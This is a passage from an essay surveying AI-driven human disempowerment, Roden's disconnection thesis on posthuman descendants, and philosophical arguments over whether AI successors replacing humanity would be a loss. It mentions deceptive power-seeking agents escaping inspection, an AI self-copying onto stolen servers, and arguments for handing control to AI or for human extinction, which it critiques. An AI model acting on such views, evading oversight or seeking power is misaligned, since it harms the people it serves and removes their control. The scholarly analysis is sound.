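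Hendrycks expects competition to weaken people's control over how AI develops. A company might at first check everything its AI does, then remove the checks to save money after a year without mistakes, and later give the AI vague goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals have to follow or lose business. Agents that only appear useful may also spread, and once AI systems develop the next generation, people have less influence over its traits. Since AI generations can be very short, this could happen within a human lifetime. One careful developer cannot prevent it, because others can release less scrupulous agents.

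Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. By this definition, he says, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. The spread of selfish AI could therefore include a great deal of ordinary automation, some of it welcome. The danger comes from deception and the pursuit of power, and the argument is most convincing where those traits are advantageous and inspectors can't detect them. Hendrycks proposes to counter them by designing AI systems' motives carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation.

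### How institutions could stop serving people

No AI has to deceive anyone in the process that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. If AI replaces the work and thought, votes and purchases may lose much of their force as well. The process might go as follows:

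1. Firms replace staff with AI because it is cheaper and better. A firm that refuses loses customers, so even a reluctant manager goes along.
2. Wages become a smaller part of national income. Businesses earn less by selling to households and more by selling to other automated businesses, so what people want has less influence on what firms produce.
3. The government collects most of its revenue from AI companies. It no longer needs a healthy and educated workforce to fund itself, and a general strike would hardly affect its budget.
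4. AI systems take over administration, policing and defence. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order that would harm their neighbours, but their replacements may carry it out.
5. AI systems write most news, entertainment and political argument, and people turn to them for company. Ideas can then spread without appealing much to humans or doing them any good.
6. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Rich automated firms lobby for favourable laws, the laws make them richer, and AI-written arguments persuade voters that this is sensible.

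People might end up with almost no influence over what happens, while still holding elections. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose even the means to feed themselves, if automated industries bid up the price of land and energy and no institution has a reason to intervene. Every AI may have done exactly what its owner asked, so even a good test of each system on its own would not detect the problem.

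The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income from natural resources instead of taxing its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and argues that such states lose their incentive to look after their people. It recommends taxing AI use before other governments lose that incentive. It also claims that most people in the three countries live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of Saudi and Omani citizens. The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on public services and jobs for their citizens but give them little political power. Norway has both oil and a strong democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. The comparison gives more reason to fear that people will lose influence than that they will starve, and it suggests that institutions can last if they are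 built before the new income arrives.

### What people could do about it

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form called the A-corp for AI agents, replies that someone must receive the profits of automation and that governments can redistribute them. People will also keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Share ownership is another defence, because citizens who own the automated firms receive the income and can tell the managers what to do.

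Votes and shares are valuable only if institutions honour them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those institutions have always needed people's cooperation, and nobody has seen how they behave without it. That does not show that they would fail. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote and partly because younger people care about them and hope for pensions of their own. These motives would have less influence if machines made the decisions, unless the machines shared them.

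*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence alone is not enough. A country that lets AI run its tax office but can still replace the system depends on AI as Butler's farmers depended on horses. If the only people who could run the office without AI have retired, a vote to replace the system may achieve nothing.

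Another reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether losing control would be bad. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AI that shared our aims might make better decisions, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. The argument is plausible for many particular decisions, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice, but the patient can change doctors. A permanent transfer would require much more confidence in the AI's values and in how they would change under the competition that Hendrycks describes.

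The same essay suggests that people could deal with problems as they appear. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a sociological reason to expect them to try. He objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as workers organising, voters punishing governments, and people resisting what they find threatening. Jedlička thinks the expectation of a technological singularity could cause an abrupt break in social life, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

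Jedlička is right that societies rarely slide towards disaster without opposition. But workers who strike have power because someone needs their work, and the process they would be resisting reduces that power. The opposition would have to succeed before most people had lost their jobs, when the danger would be easiest to dismiss. It might also go wrong, since Jedlička expects serious conflict and does not promise that it would leave people in control.

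### Whether human labour is losing its value

All of this depends on AI replacing most human labour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how people in the industry disagree about whether it will. The investor Marc Andreessen expects automation to lower prices, speed up growth and create new kinds of work, as tractors did when they replaced farm labourers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have suggested that demand for human labour will disappear. The comparison with tractors is weak if AI can learn a new job as quickly and cheaply as a person can, because tractors could not do the new jobs that labourers moved into.

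Employment data are mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment among more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The decline does not measure unemployment, since some young workers may have found other jobs. Employers may also have cut junior hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Earlier Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours in exposed occupations. Both studies predate the AI agents now in use, so they are weak evidence about the present.

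Neither result comes close to the near-total replacement that Kulveit and colleagues discuss. Young workers may be the first workers employers can do without, or the only ones if experience remains valuable.

Stable employment would not be reliable reassurance either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models two patterns of displacement. In the first, firms employ people and AI together and gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. In the second, some firms use only people and others only machines, and a small improvement in AI can make the machine firms cheaper and put all the human firms out of business at once. In the second pattern, employment could look healthy until shortly before it collapsed, leaving little time to respond.

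It would help to track where governments get their money as well as how many people have jobs. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes still supply most federal revenue, so the government has a strong financial interest in its citizens' ability to earn.

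## When a descendant stops being human, 2012 to 2018

Any account of succession needs a way to tell when a descendant has stopped being human. Agar used species membership, and Bostrom used greatly increased capacities. Between 2012 and 2018 the philosopher David Roden developed a third test, based on whether the descendant could manage without human society. He shares some ground with an older school whose members doubt that "human" ever had a clear enough meaning for such tests.

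### Critical posthumanism

Critical posthumanism is a movement in literary and cultural theory. Its members reject the idea that a human being is a self-contained, rational individual, separate from animals, machines and the surrounding world. John Danaher, writing for IEET, says Descartes's version of this idea is one of their most common targets.

Donna Haraway's *A Manifesto for Cyborgs* (1985) used the cyborg, a hybrid of machine and organism, as an image of what people already are. If a man has a pacemaker and keeps his appointments in a notebook, it isn't obvious where he stops and his equipment begins. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), N. Katherine Hayles attacked the belief, which she found in Moravec, that a mind is a pattern of information and could leave its body without loss. Cary Wolfe argued in *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010) that humanists condemn cruelty to animals and discrimination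 against disabled people, but that their idea of what makes humans special helps produce both. Malík's *Wrestling with the Posthuman* (2022) quotes a similar charge from Rosi Braidotti's *The Posthuman* (2013), that once rational self-government is the mark of the human, anyone who seems to lack it counts as inferior.

For these writers, the posthuman is mainly a new way of understanding ourselves. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) calls the posthuman a figure and posthumanism a discourse, and says that Haraway, Braidotti and to some extent Hayles use such figures for their subversive political potential. In this sense, people could become posthuman by changing their ideas without changing their bodies.

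Rose (2024), in *The discipline and the normative deficit*, objects that these writers don't explain why anyone should behave differently if the border between humans and animals is false. The obvious explanations appeal to equality and respect, which are humanist values. He also complains that Hayles and Wolfe treat all humanism as liberal individualism. His objection is serious for anyone who wants to discard humanist ethics altogether, but less so for Wolfe, who by Rose's own account wants to achieve humanist aims by giving up the theory of human nature beneath them.

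The critical posthumanists could be right on every point and still leave it open whether any nonhuman beings will descend from us.

### Assessing posthumans or ignoring them

In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), Roden took up that possibility and called his position speculative posthumanism. In his 2012 essay *The Disconnection Thesis*, he stated it as the claim that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. He doesn't recommend this, whereas transhumanists think people ought to use technology to improve human capacities. A speculative posthumanist may think posthumans are possible and dread them.

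The claim is weaker than the prediction in Vinge's essay because it does not require runaway growth in intelligence. Roden supports it by pointing out that natural selection has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and that nothing about our own period seems special enough to rule out comparable novelty. This makes posthumans credible in the very long run, but it does not show how likely they are in any particular century.

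He writes of "alteration" because Bostrom's definition, which requires a great increase in some capacity, would miss some candidates. For example, people who linked their brains might come to share a rich, wordless form of thought and gradually lose language. They would then be unable to hold beliefs that can be stated in a sentence, such as that Lima is in Peru. They would have lost a central human capacity and gained one we have no concept for. Another example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective with great technical power whose members have lost the capacity to reflect and act for themselves. It is hard to say whether either group is above or below us, but both seem to have stopped being human.

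Such beings create what Roden calls the posthuman impasse. People whose research might lead to posthumans seem obliged to assess that outcome, because the stakes are enormous and the work is theirs. Roden calls this accounting. But posthumans might think and feel so differently that no human could judge whether their lives were worth living. The alternative, discounting, is to consider only what the research will do for humans and their modestly enhanced relatives, but that seems irresponsible.

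In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, an economy of software agents trades too fast for anyone with a personal consciousness to keep up, and pulverises inhabited planets for more productive uses. Stross can stipulate that this is dreadful because he made it up. Roden doubts that we could be so confident about real posthumans, and he will not assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans. He is too cautious about one part of the assessment. We may be unable to judge what the software agents have gained, if anything, but we can judge what has happened to the people on the planets.

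### The Wide Human and its descendants

If a machine can descend from humanity, humanity must include more than a biological species. Roden therefore distinguishes narrow humans, who are members of *Homo sapiens*, from the Wide Human, a planet-wide network of people, tools, institutions, languages and domesticated life.

He argues that people have never been separable from this network. Herders who invented dairy farming unintentionally changed their descendants' bodies, because dairy farming favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposes that early symbols similarly changed the brain by giving an advantage to children who were good at learning them. A person can multiply two ten-digit numbers only because earlier people devised numerals and a routine for using them. Cities and financial markets also depend on people, much as an animal depends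 on its organs.

On this account, something is widely human for as long as it depends on the Wide Human to keep functioning and contributes to the Wide Human's operations to some degree. This definition need not be circular, because we can point to the existing network, as we might point to a particular orchestra, and then work out what belongs to it.

Roden next defines descent in a way that covers children, uploads and AI alike. An entity is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process caused by

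- (A) a part of the Wide Human, or
- (B) a wide human descendant.

The definition is recursive because clause B applies to its own results. An AI built by engineers is a wide human descendant by clause A. If that AI designs another without their help, the second is a descendant by clause B. The same is true of anything the second one makes, and the chain can continue for a million generations without further human involvement.

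A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if

- (I) it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
- (II) it is a wide descendant of such a being.

This is the disconnection thesis. Clause II covers cases such as a machine built on an asteroid by disconnected machines, which was never part of the Wide Human and so cannot have ceased to belong to it.

Taken literally, clause II also counts some biological humans as posthuman. Suppose that disconnected machines raise human babies from frozen embryos. The babies would be posthuman because they result from a technically mediated process that posthumans caused, and they would remain posthuman even if they grew up, travelled to Earth and found work there. Roden could avoid this by requiring that the descendants also live outside the Wide Human, but he would then have to say that posthumans can become human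 again by joining it.

An abstract for the essay *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* had earlier used "disconnection" for the possibility that humans could not understand posthuman lives or measure them against human values. The later definition is easier to apply, since an engineer could determine whether a group of machines can repair itself, while philosophers might never settle whether its values can be measured against ours.

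### Leaving without losing an essence

Many people think that being human means having a human nature, or essence, which is a set of properties that no human can lack. An essence would offer a way out of the impasse. If humans are essentially capable of moral deliberation, for example, then one way to become posthuman is to lose that capacity, which we can judge by asking how bad the loss would be. Roden compares this method to negative theology, in which believers describe God only by saying what He is not.

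He rejects essences because our best explanations of how living things and societies arose don't seem to need them. Natural selection builds new forms from differences between particular organisms, without an ideal type to guide it. Following the philosopher Manuel DeLanda and others, he treats a species as one large individual, scattered across space and time, with organisms as its parts. The Wide Human is the same sort of individual. A cellist belongs to an orchestra because she plays in it, whatever else she has in common with the other players, so you can't infer anything about her character from the fact that she has left. Likewise, you can't infer what a descendant is like inside from the fact that it has left the Wide Human.

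The disconnection thesis does not depend on whether humans have an essence, so a reader who believes they do could still use Roden's definition to identify who has left the network.

Agar's test, reproductive isolation, also avoids essences, and Roden classes it as a variant of his own approach. But he thinks Agar applies a concept from the evolutionary past to a future where it may not apply. Gene transfer would weaken the barriers between species, as Buchanan had argued. More seriously, the concept covers only beings that reproduce sexually. Neither an AI nor a toaster can have children with a human, so infertility cannot show which of them has stopped being human.

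### Five cases

The cases below apply the definition to different kinds of descendant.

| Case | What it needs from the Wide Human | Posthuman? |
|---|---|---|
| A toothbrush | People to make it and use it | No |
| A pet pig | An owner who feeds and houses it | No |
| A healthy woman of 170 with a job | Shops, doctors, colleagues and a shared language | No |
| An upload on a company's servers | Staff, spare parts and electricity | No |
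| Machines that mine, build, repair and copy themselves unaided | Nothing | Yes |

The toothbrush and the pig are Roden's examples of things that are widely but not narrowly human. If the pig escapes and thrives in the woods, it has left the network, but it is still not posthuman, because it didn't become independent through technical alteration. Centuries of breeding have altered pigs, though, and if breeders had produced one that could survive in the wild only because of their work, the definition would seem to count it as posthuman.

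The woman of 170 is posthuman by Bostrom's definition and widely human by Roden's. The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Engineers might, for example, alter the bodies of people with ordinary intelligence and lifespans so that they could live on sunlight and Martian soil. If these people left Earth and never needed anything from it again, they would be posthuman by Roden's definition, though they might have no capacity that Bostrom would count as posthuman.

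An upload might think a thousand times as fast as we do and find our conversation unbearable, but it still belongs to the Wide Human because it needs people to replace its disks.

The self-copying machines differ from all of these because, after disconnection, they would no longer need the people left behind to feed and repair them. Butler expected machines to treat us kindly because of that need. Without it, they might still be kind, but for some other reason.

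In 2012, Roden could say that no existing AI came close to disconnection, because humans had to build and maintain AI systems and human artefacts had to power them. Most of this is still true at the end of 2026. AI still needs human help to build its successors, as Dario Amodei said in November, although that might change soon. Even an AI that designed its successors alone would still need people to run the factories that make its chips and the grids that supply its electricity. Automating AI research would not lead to disconnection until machines had also taken over a very large amount of mining, manufacturing and repair.

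A harder case is an AI that copies itself onto stolen servers, depending completely on the Wide Human but contributing nothing to it. Roden's definition of the widely human requires both dependence and contribution, so by that definition the AI no longer belongs and is posthuman. Yet he also describes disconnection as the capacity to function and replicate outside the human network, which this AI lacks, since it would stop if the power went out. He surely intends the second description, because the first would also classify a useless computer virus as posthuman.

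### Degrees of disconnection

Disconnection could be gradual. Roden suggests that the wordless thinkers described earlier might drift out of human society over several lifetimes because they could no longer take part in its conversations, contracts and courts. He compares their way of thinking to the bodily differences that keep two species from interbreeding. Some might keep a slight ability to talk to us, so the separation would be only partial.

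A colony of machines on the Moon might at first import nearly all of its parts from Earth, then half, and eventually only one kind of chip. Because its dependence would shrink gradually, any date we chose for its disconnection would be somewhat arbitrary. The colony might also be able to make the last chip itself for years before doing so. Roden sometimes defines disconnection by what a being is capable of and sometimes by what it actually does. Under the first definition, the colony could be posthuman without anyone on Earth having noticed a change.

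Roden also thinks that nobody could know the moral character of a disconnection beforehand. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Disconnection is defined by independence alone, so very different technologies could bring it about and very different beings could result.
2. The only sure proof that a technology can do this is a working example.
3. So disconnection is probably "diachronically emergent", meaning that it results from a process over time and nobody could infer it from the starting conditions.
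4. What is emergent in this way can be learned only by letting the process run.
5. So we cannot predict the morally important features of posthumans before they exist.

Once a descendant has stopped being human, people could use what they saw to predict later cases. Roden also denies that posthumans would have to be incomprehensible. He rejects essences, so he thinks human understanding has no fixed limit that would put posthumans beyond it. In his view, the technology that produced them might also produce interpreters who could think in both human and posthuman ways.

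The argument moves too quickly from the definition to our ignorance. The definition of a ship leaves open whether it will sink, but a naval architect may have a very good idea from the drawings. Similarly, the word "posthuman" could be uninformative even if people knew a great deal about particular machines, including what their makers had designed them to do and how earlier versions had behaved. The second step concerns proof, but people usually act on evidence that falls well short of it. People can also learn about some emergent processes by simulating them. Roden replies in the earlier abstract that a simulation powerful enough to predict a disconnection might be powerful enough to cause one. That might be true of a complete simulation, but a partial one could still reveal a serious danger.

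His conclusion is more plausible for the distant future, since no one has designs to examine for beings two hundred years away. He says nineteenth-century forecasters could not have guessed that Frege's and Boole's work on formal languages would lead to computer programming and all its consequences.

### An interest in making posthumans

From these premises, Roden draws a surprising practical conclusion:

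1. We ought to assess the posthumans that our technology might produce.
2. We shall be in a better position to do so once posthumans exist.
3. So we have an interest in bringing them about, or in becoming posthuman ourselves, where this would help us to understand them.

In the earlier abstract, he went further and wrote of "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration". He preferred becoming posthuman to watching others do it, because those who changed might help shape posthuman life.

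The natural objection rests on the precautionary principle, which in its various forms puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to do something that might cause widespread harm than on those who want to stop them. Roden admits that some disconnections could be disastrous for humans and might even lead to their rapid extinction. If nobody can show in advance that a disconnection will be safe, the principle seems to forbid it.

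Roden replies that a principle strict enough to forbid every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly everything, including giving up a technology, since that also has uncertain effects. A more reasonable principle would require some evidence of harm before anyone acted on it. But if disconnections are emergent, that evidence will not exist until technical change has brought us close to one. He concludes that even cautious people have to get close enough to see the danger, so working towards posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

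He is right about the strictest version of the principle, but what he says about the brink undermines the rest of his reply. If people at the brink can tell whether the coming disconnection would be bad, they don't need to create posthumans to judge them, and they should go as far as the brink and stop if they dislike what they see. If they can't tell, going to the brink gives them no warning, so the reply doesn't help a cautious person.

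Having an interest in knowing something is also different from having an interest in bringing it about. For example, someone might learn a great deal about a mushroom by eating it, yet have no interest in eating it.

A calculation with invented figures shows what the argument leaves out. Suppose that a disconnection is equally likely to be worth 100 or −1,000 to everyone affected. If people cannot undo it, the expected value of going ahead is

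0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450.

They will learn which kind it was, but only when the knowledge can no longer help them. If they could reverse a bad disconnection at a total cost of 20, the expected value would be

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−20) = 40,

and the experiment would be worth making. Roden might protest that nobody has any basis for such numbers. But then he has no basis for thinking that our interest in understanding posthumans outweighs our interest in surviving them.

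In the abstract, he answered the precautionary objection differently, claiming that precaution is justified only when we know what the worst case is, and that speculative posthumanism rules out knowing this. But we know enough about one very bad case, which is that everyone could die.

His book *Posthuman Life* (2014) gives another answer. Kasper Raus, in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises it as the claim that precaution presupposes a control over technology that we do not have. Each technique multiplies the uses of others, often in distant fields, so we may already have begun the process that leads to posthumans without being able to say which technology started it. This argument counts equally against Roden's own advice. If nobody controls the process, telling people to make posthumans is as pointless as telling them not to. People who do have some control, such as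 those at a company deciding how long to wait before using one AI model to improve the next, can use it to be careful.

Disconnection can come by degrees, so people might still learn something from small, partial and reversible cases. For example, a few volunteers could acquire a new form of thought while keeping their old one, tell the rest of us something about it, and give it up again if they chose. Even then, we should want to know whether they approved of the change because it was good or because it had altered what they approved of.

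### What counts as an agent

The definition so far is too broad. Disused ships and discarded phones have lost their place in human life, but calling them posthuman would be silly. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) says that only agents can disconnect, so he has to explain what an agent is.

One option is to define agency strictly. The philosopher Daryl Wennemann holds that a true agent is a person, who can answer for her actions and reflect on herself as a member of a community. Roden calls this sort of view bounded posthumanism. If it is right, any posthuman agent will be social and probably able to speak, however odd its body. Roden thinks it assumes too much about beings no one has met. It would also deny agency to nearly all animals.

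*Posthuman Life* had proposed a less demanding notion, functional autonomy. A functionally autonomous system maintains itself, uses its surroundings to survive, and becomes useful to other things. Functional autonomy comes in degrees. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, while learning a new skill increases it. A system could have a high degree of it without having any principles.

The notion is perhaps too broad. A laboratory might alter a bacterium to eat plastic, and the bacterium might then live in the sea. It would maintain and copy itself, and it would have left the Wide Human because of a technical alteration, so by Roden's definition it would seem to be posthuman. Roden also says that speculative posthumanism concerns "powerful" nonhuman agents, which excludes most bacteria, but he then needs to explain what counts as powerful.

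Roden is more troubled by agents at the opposite extreme. He calls an agent hyperplastic if it can change its own structure as finely as it likes without losing its ability to make further changes. If mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other, a hyperplastic agent could never work out what it would believe or want after altering itself, or whether an alteration would delete a belief it already had. It would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire. We could not use them to understand it either, and we might not be able to recognise it as an agent at all.

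This produces a dilemma. If there can be agents that nobody could recognise, the concept of an agent applies to things we have no way of applying it to. If there cannot, "agent" just means whatever our present habits dispose us to call one, which is a poor guide to a future without us. Some philosophers would defend the second answer by saying that to be an agent is to take part in social practices. Roden had already argued that this explanation is incomplete. He thinks its most plausible version counts behaviour as a practice if a competent interpreter would judge it to be one, which leaves the interpreter's own agency unexplained. He concludes that the disconnection thesis gives no criteria for when a disconnection has occurred. In the most extreme version of his view, even the distinction between the Wide Human and the posthuman no longer has a clear meaning.

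The hyperplastic agent is less of a threat to the thesis than Roden supposes. A person who knows nothing about the brain can still learn that coffee keeps her awake and that whisky makes her sentimental. As long as there are some regularities like these, an agent could discover by trial which alterations change its wishes, even if it could not deduce them. Roden's argument requires that there be no such regularities, a much stronger assumption than the one he states. He also concedes that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours.

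A concept that fails in the hardest cases can still be useful in others. If machines on the Moon were mining metal and building more machines, we could suspect a disconnection without a complete theory of agency. Something that lived among us unnoticed would be much harder to identify, and Roden is right that no definition would help in that case.

### Criticism of *Posthuman Life*

Raus admires the book's clarity but thinks Roden should have distinguished agency from moral agency. A being can act without being able to act rightly or wrongly, and a world of powerful agents of that kind might be the end of morality as we know it. When Roden discusses moral agents, he follows a tradition in which they deliberate about which principles to live by, so posthumans who deliberated better than we do might also be more moral. Raus objects that this omits motivation and emotion. A person can reason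 well about promises and still break them. Raus also finds the book's hopeful ending somewhat surprising, given the dangers described earlier.

The essayist Rick Searle raises a different objection in *The King of Weird Futures*. He doubts that beings who leave the Wide Human would differ from us more than beings who emerge within it. Isolation changed the animals of the Galápagos because each island's population evolved separately. Technology now develops quickly, continuously and all over the world, so Searle expects the greatest changes to come from the middle of the network, where the resources are, rather than from an outpost in space.

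This criticism does not refute the definition, because Roden never says that disconnected beings must be very different from us, but it does point to a serious limitation. Suppose that AI systems gradually take over the mines, power stations, chip factories and governments, and that the last humans then die out. The machines still operate in our cities, maintain our equipment and depend on the same network as before, except that it no longer contains any people. It is unclear whether they have disconnected from the Wide Human or inherited it.

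If a being stays in the network by depending on any of its other parts, the machines are still widely human, and humanity in the wide sense has survived even though people are extinct. If the being must depend on people in particular, the machines became posthuman when they could manage without us, perhaps long before people died out. The second answer is better, and it fits Roden's remark that people are at present "obligatory" parts of technical systems. But it requires him to privilege narrow humans in a network he introduced partly to avoid privileging them. Roden comes close to admitting this in 2018, when he worries that the Wide Human may be one more way of asserting human privilege.

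Searle also finds little in the book to guide anyone who has to regulate dangerous technology. He accepts that there is no human essence but denies that this leaves us free to create whatever posthumans we like. He thinks people should apply what they have learned from their history, about cruelty for instance, to any beings they make, as a parent who had a hard childhood tries to spare his children the same. At the very least, he thinks, posthumans should suffer less than we do. He fears that they will instead emerge from military or corporate competition, because most of the money goes there.

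Roden could answer that we cannot know what would make a posthuman suffer. That may be true of posthumans in the distant future, but the people who build the first ones will know more, since they will have chosen many of their traits. If the builders have no idea whether those traits involve suffering, they have a reason to find out before making many posthumans.

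## Whether replacing humanity would be a loss, 2013 to 2024

Someone could accept Roden's definition of which descendants have left humanity and still not mind if only those descendants remained. Killing everyone to make room for successors would be dreadful, however good the successors were, and hardly any philosopher has defended it. A peaceful replacement, in which nobody dies early, the last humans grow old in comfort, and their successors live well, is harder to judge. Between 2013 and 2024, philosophers disagreed about whether even that would be a loss.

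### Why people want others to follow them

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects this news to dismay them and make many of their activities seem pointless. Someone working on a cancer treatment that is fifty years away, for example, would have little reason to continue. Because the asteroid would not shorten or spoil the readers' own lives, Scheffler concludes that people care about more than their own experiences.

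The asteroid would also kill the reader's children and friends, which could explain the dismay by itself. Scheffler therefore considers another disaster, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which the whole human race becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks this would dismay us too, although we live quite calmly with the knowledge that everyone now alive will die. He concludes that in some ways the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival.

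Even if he is right about how people would react, this does not settle what sort of strangers we need. The cancer researcher needs patients who can get cancer, so a population of machines would be no use to her. A composer's listeners could be anyone who enjoys music, human or not.

### Attachment to humanity

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argued that our reasons to care about the future come mainly from attachment rather than from a duty to fill it with as much well-being as possible. People love humanity, and they value particular things that only humans keep going, such as sciences, religions and ways of making music. Valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. Reasons of this kind don't require humanity to be better than its possible successors. Similarly, a woman whose brother is ill wants him to recover, and she wouldn't be comforted to know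 that a kinder person could take his place.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), defended a general bias in favour of existing valuable things. He thought we have a reason not to destroy such a thing even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. It might be valuable in itself, like a fine old building, or only to its owner, like the eraser Cohen had used since he became a lecturer. He allowed that a large enough gain could justify the exchange. If the bias applies to humanity, replacing us would make sense only if our successors were much better than us.

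A peaceful replacement doesn't destroy anybody. Each person lives a full life, and humanity ends only because no new generation follows, much as a language ends when its last speakers die without having taught it to anyone. Cohen's bias toward preserving existing valuable things is therefore relevant only if humanity as a whole is valuable in its own right.

Johann Frick argued in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for individual people. He denied that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, since nobody suffers by never existing. But he thought humanity's final value does give us a reason to ensure that it survives. This is not a reason to favour a larger population, just as someone who values tigers wants the species to survive but need not want as many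 tigers as possible.

Frick bases humanity's value on capacities such as reasoning, acting morally and making art. A successor could have all of these, so his argument alone supports the survival of some being with those capacities, human or not. Combined with Cohen's bias toward valuable things that already exist, it gives us a reason to prefer humanity, though a large enough gain can outweigh that reason.

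Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagines benevolent and far-sighted aliens who know our history and conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us. Williams thinks a human who weighed their case impartially and joined them would have misunderstood the situation, and that the right question to ask him is which side he is on. He denies that this loyalty is like racism, because racists usually feel obliged to invent faults in their victims, whereas "he is a human being" can by itself be a reason to help someone. He also denies that there is a cosmic point of view from which anyone could measure how important humans are.

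The aliens in Williams's example intend to get rid of us, and people may defend themselves against even attackers with excellent motives. His argument is less helpful when nobody attacks. Parents who freely chose artificial heirs would not be joining an enemy, and they might see the heirs as on their own side.

### Whether it matters when humanity ends

Humanity will presumably die out at some point. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman argued that, from an impersonal and timeless point of view, it is hard to find a good reason why this should happen later rather than sooner. The conclusion is most persuasive to people who think the total number of humans does not matter. If having twenty billion people alive at once is no better than having ten billion, it is not obvious why two hundred generations should be better than one hundred. Human history also has no natural plot that an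 early end would leave unfinished.

Lenman accepts that living people have reasons to care, because they want their children and projects to do well and would not like to be the last generation. But these reasons depend on the concerns of particular generations.

Scheffler has little reason to disagree, since he also bases our reasons on what living people care about. If both are right, replacement is a loss only as long as somebody would mind it. A last generation that came to love its artificial heirs as much as earlier people loved their grandchildren might have nothing to regret.

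### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), goes further and argues that humanity ought to bring about its own extinction. His argument runs as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
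3. If we could make future generations far better off, and it would cost us comparatively little, we should do it, even if this changes who will exist. (Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.)
4. The land, energy and materials that support humans could support artificial creatures with much better lives.
5. Replacement would not cost existing people very much.
6. So, once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

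Shiller takes the first two steps for granted. He defends the third by comparing it with a principle most people already accept, that we should not make ourselves slightly richer by making future generations much worse off. But a polluting policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people born into the polluted world would not have existed without the policy. If their lives are worth living, it has not made any of them worse off, yet most of us still think it is wrong.

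Shiller infers that our duty concerns how well off future people will be, whoever they are. We are then comparing one possible population with another, and there is no longer a clear difference between lowering future well-being and failing to raise it. He adds that nearly every policy both helps and harms the distant future, so hardly any would be permissible if only the harm counted.

But perhaps the pollution is wrong because each generation must leave the next with the means to live decently, though it need not keep improving on that. Pollution that condemned people to hunger would break this rule, but declining to replace well-fed humans with ecstatic machines would not. A policy's benefits could still count in its favour under this rule, because they help keep future people above the minimum.

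Shiller also compares his proposal with Julian Savulescu's 2001 principle of procreative beneficence, which holds that people choosing among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. For example, a couple with several embryos would have reason to avoid one that carries a painful disease. Shiller sees no reason to prefer a biological child to an artificial one that would have a better life, and he considers it irrelevant that the artificial child is made of silicon.

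The comparison with Savulescu assumes that the artificial being would be the couple's child in whatever sense matters to them. Savulescu's argument is about which of their possible children parents should have, but many parents would see Shiller's proposal as a request to remain childless so that a happier stranger can have the money.

### Three objections and a few remaining humans

Shiller first considers the objection that imperfection improves our lives, since an achievement means more if it was difficult and might have failed. He replies that engineers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, including mortality or a gambling problem. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to give humans exactly the right amount of misery, and that we don't teach our children to waste money so that they will appreciate being solvent later.

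Another objection is that people could perfect themselves. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies and minds as complicated as ours. He adds that humans need so much food and space that even a perfected humanity would use resources that could support many more artificial creatures.

This reply changes the argument, because if perfected humans were as happy as the machines, the machines' only remaining advantage would be that there could be more of them. Yet Shiller also cites Lenman's paper as a convincing argument that an earlier end for humanity is not bad in itself, and that argument is hard to accept if more happy beings make the world better.

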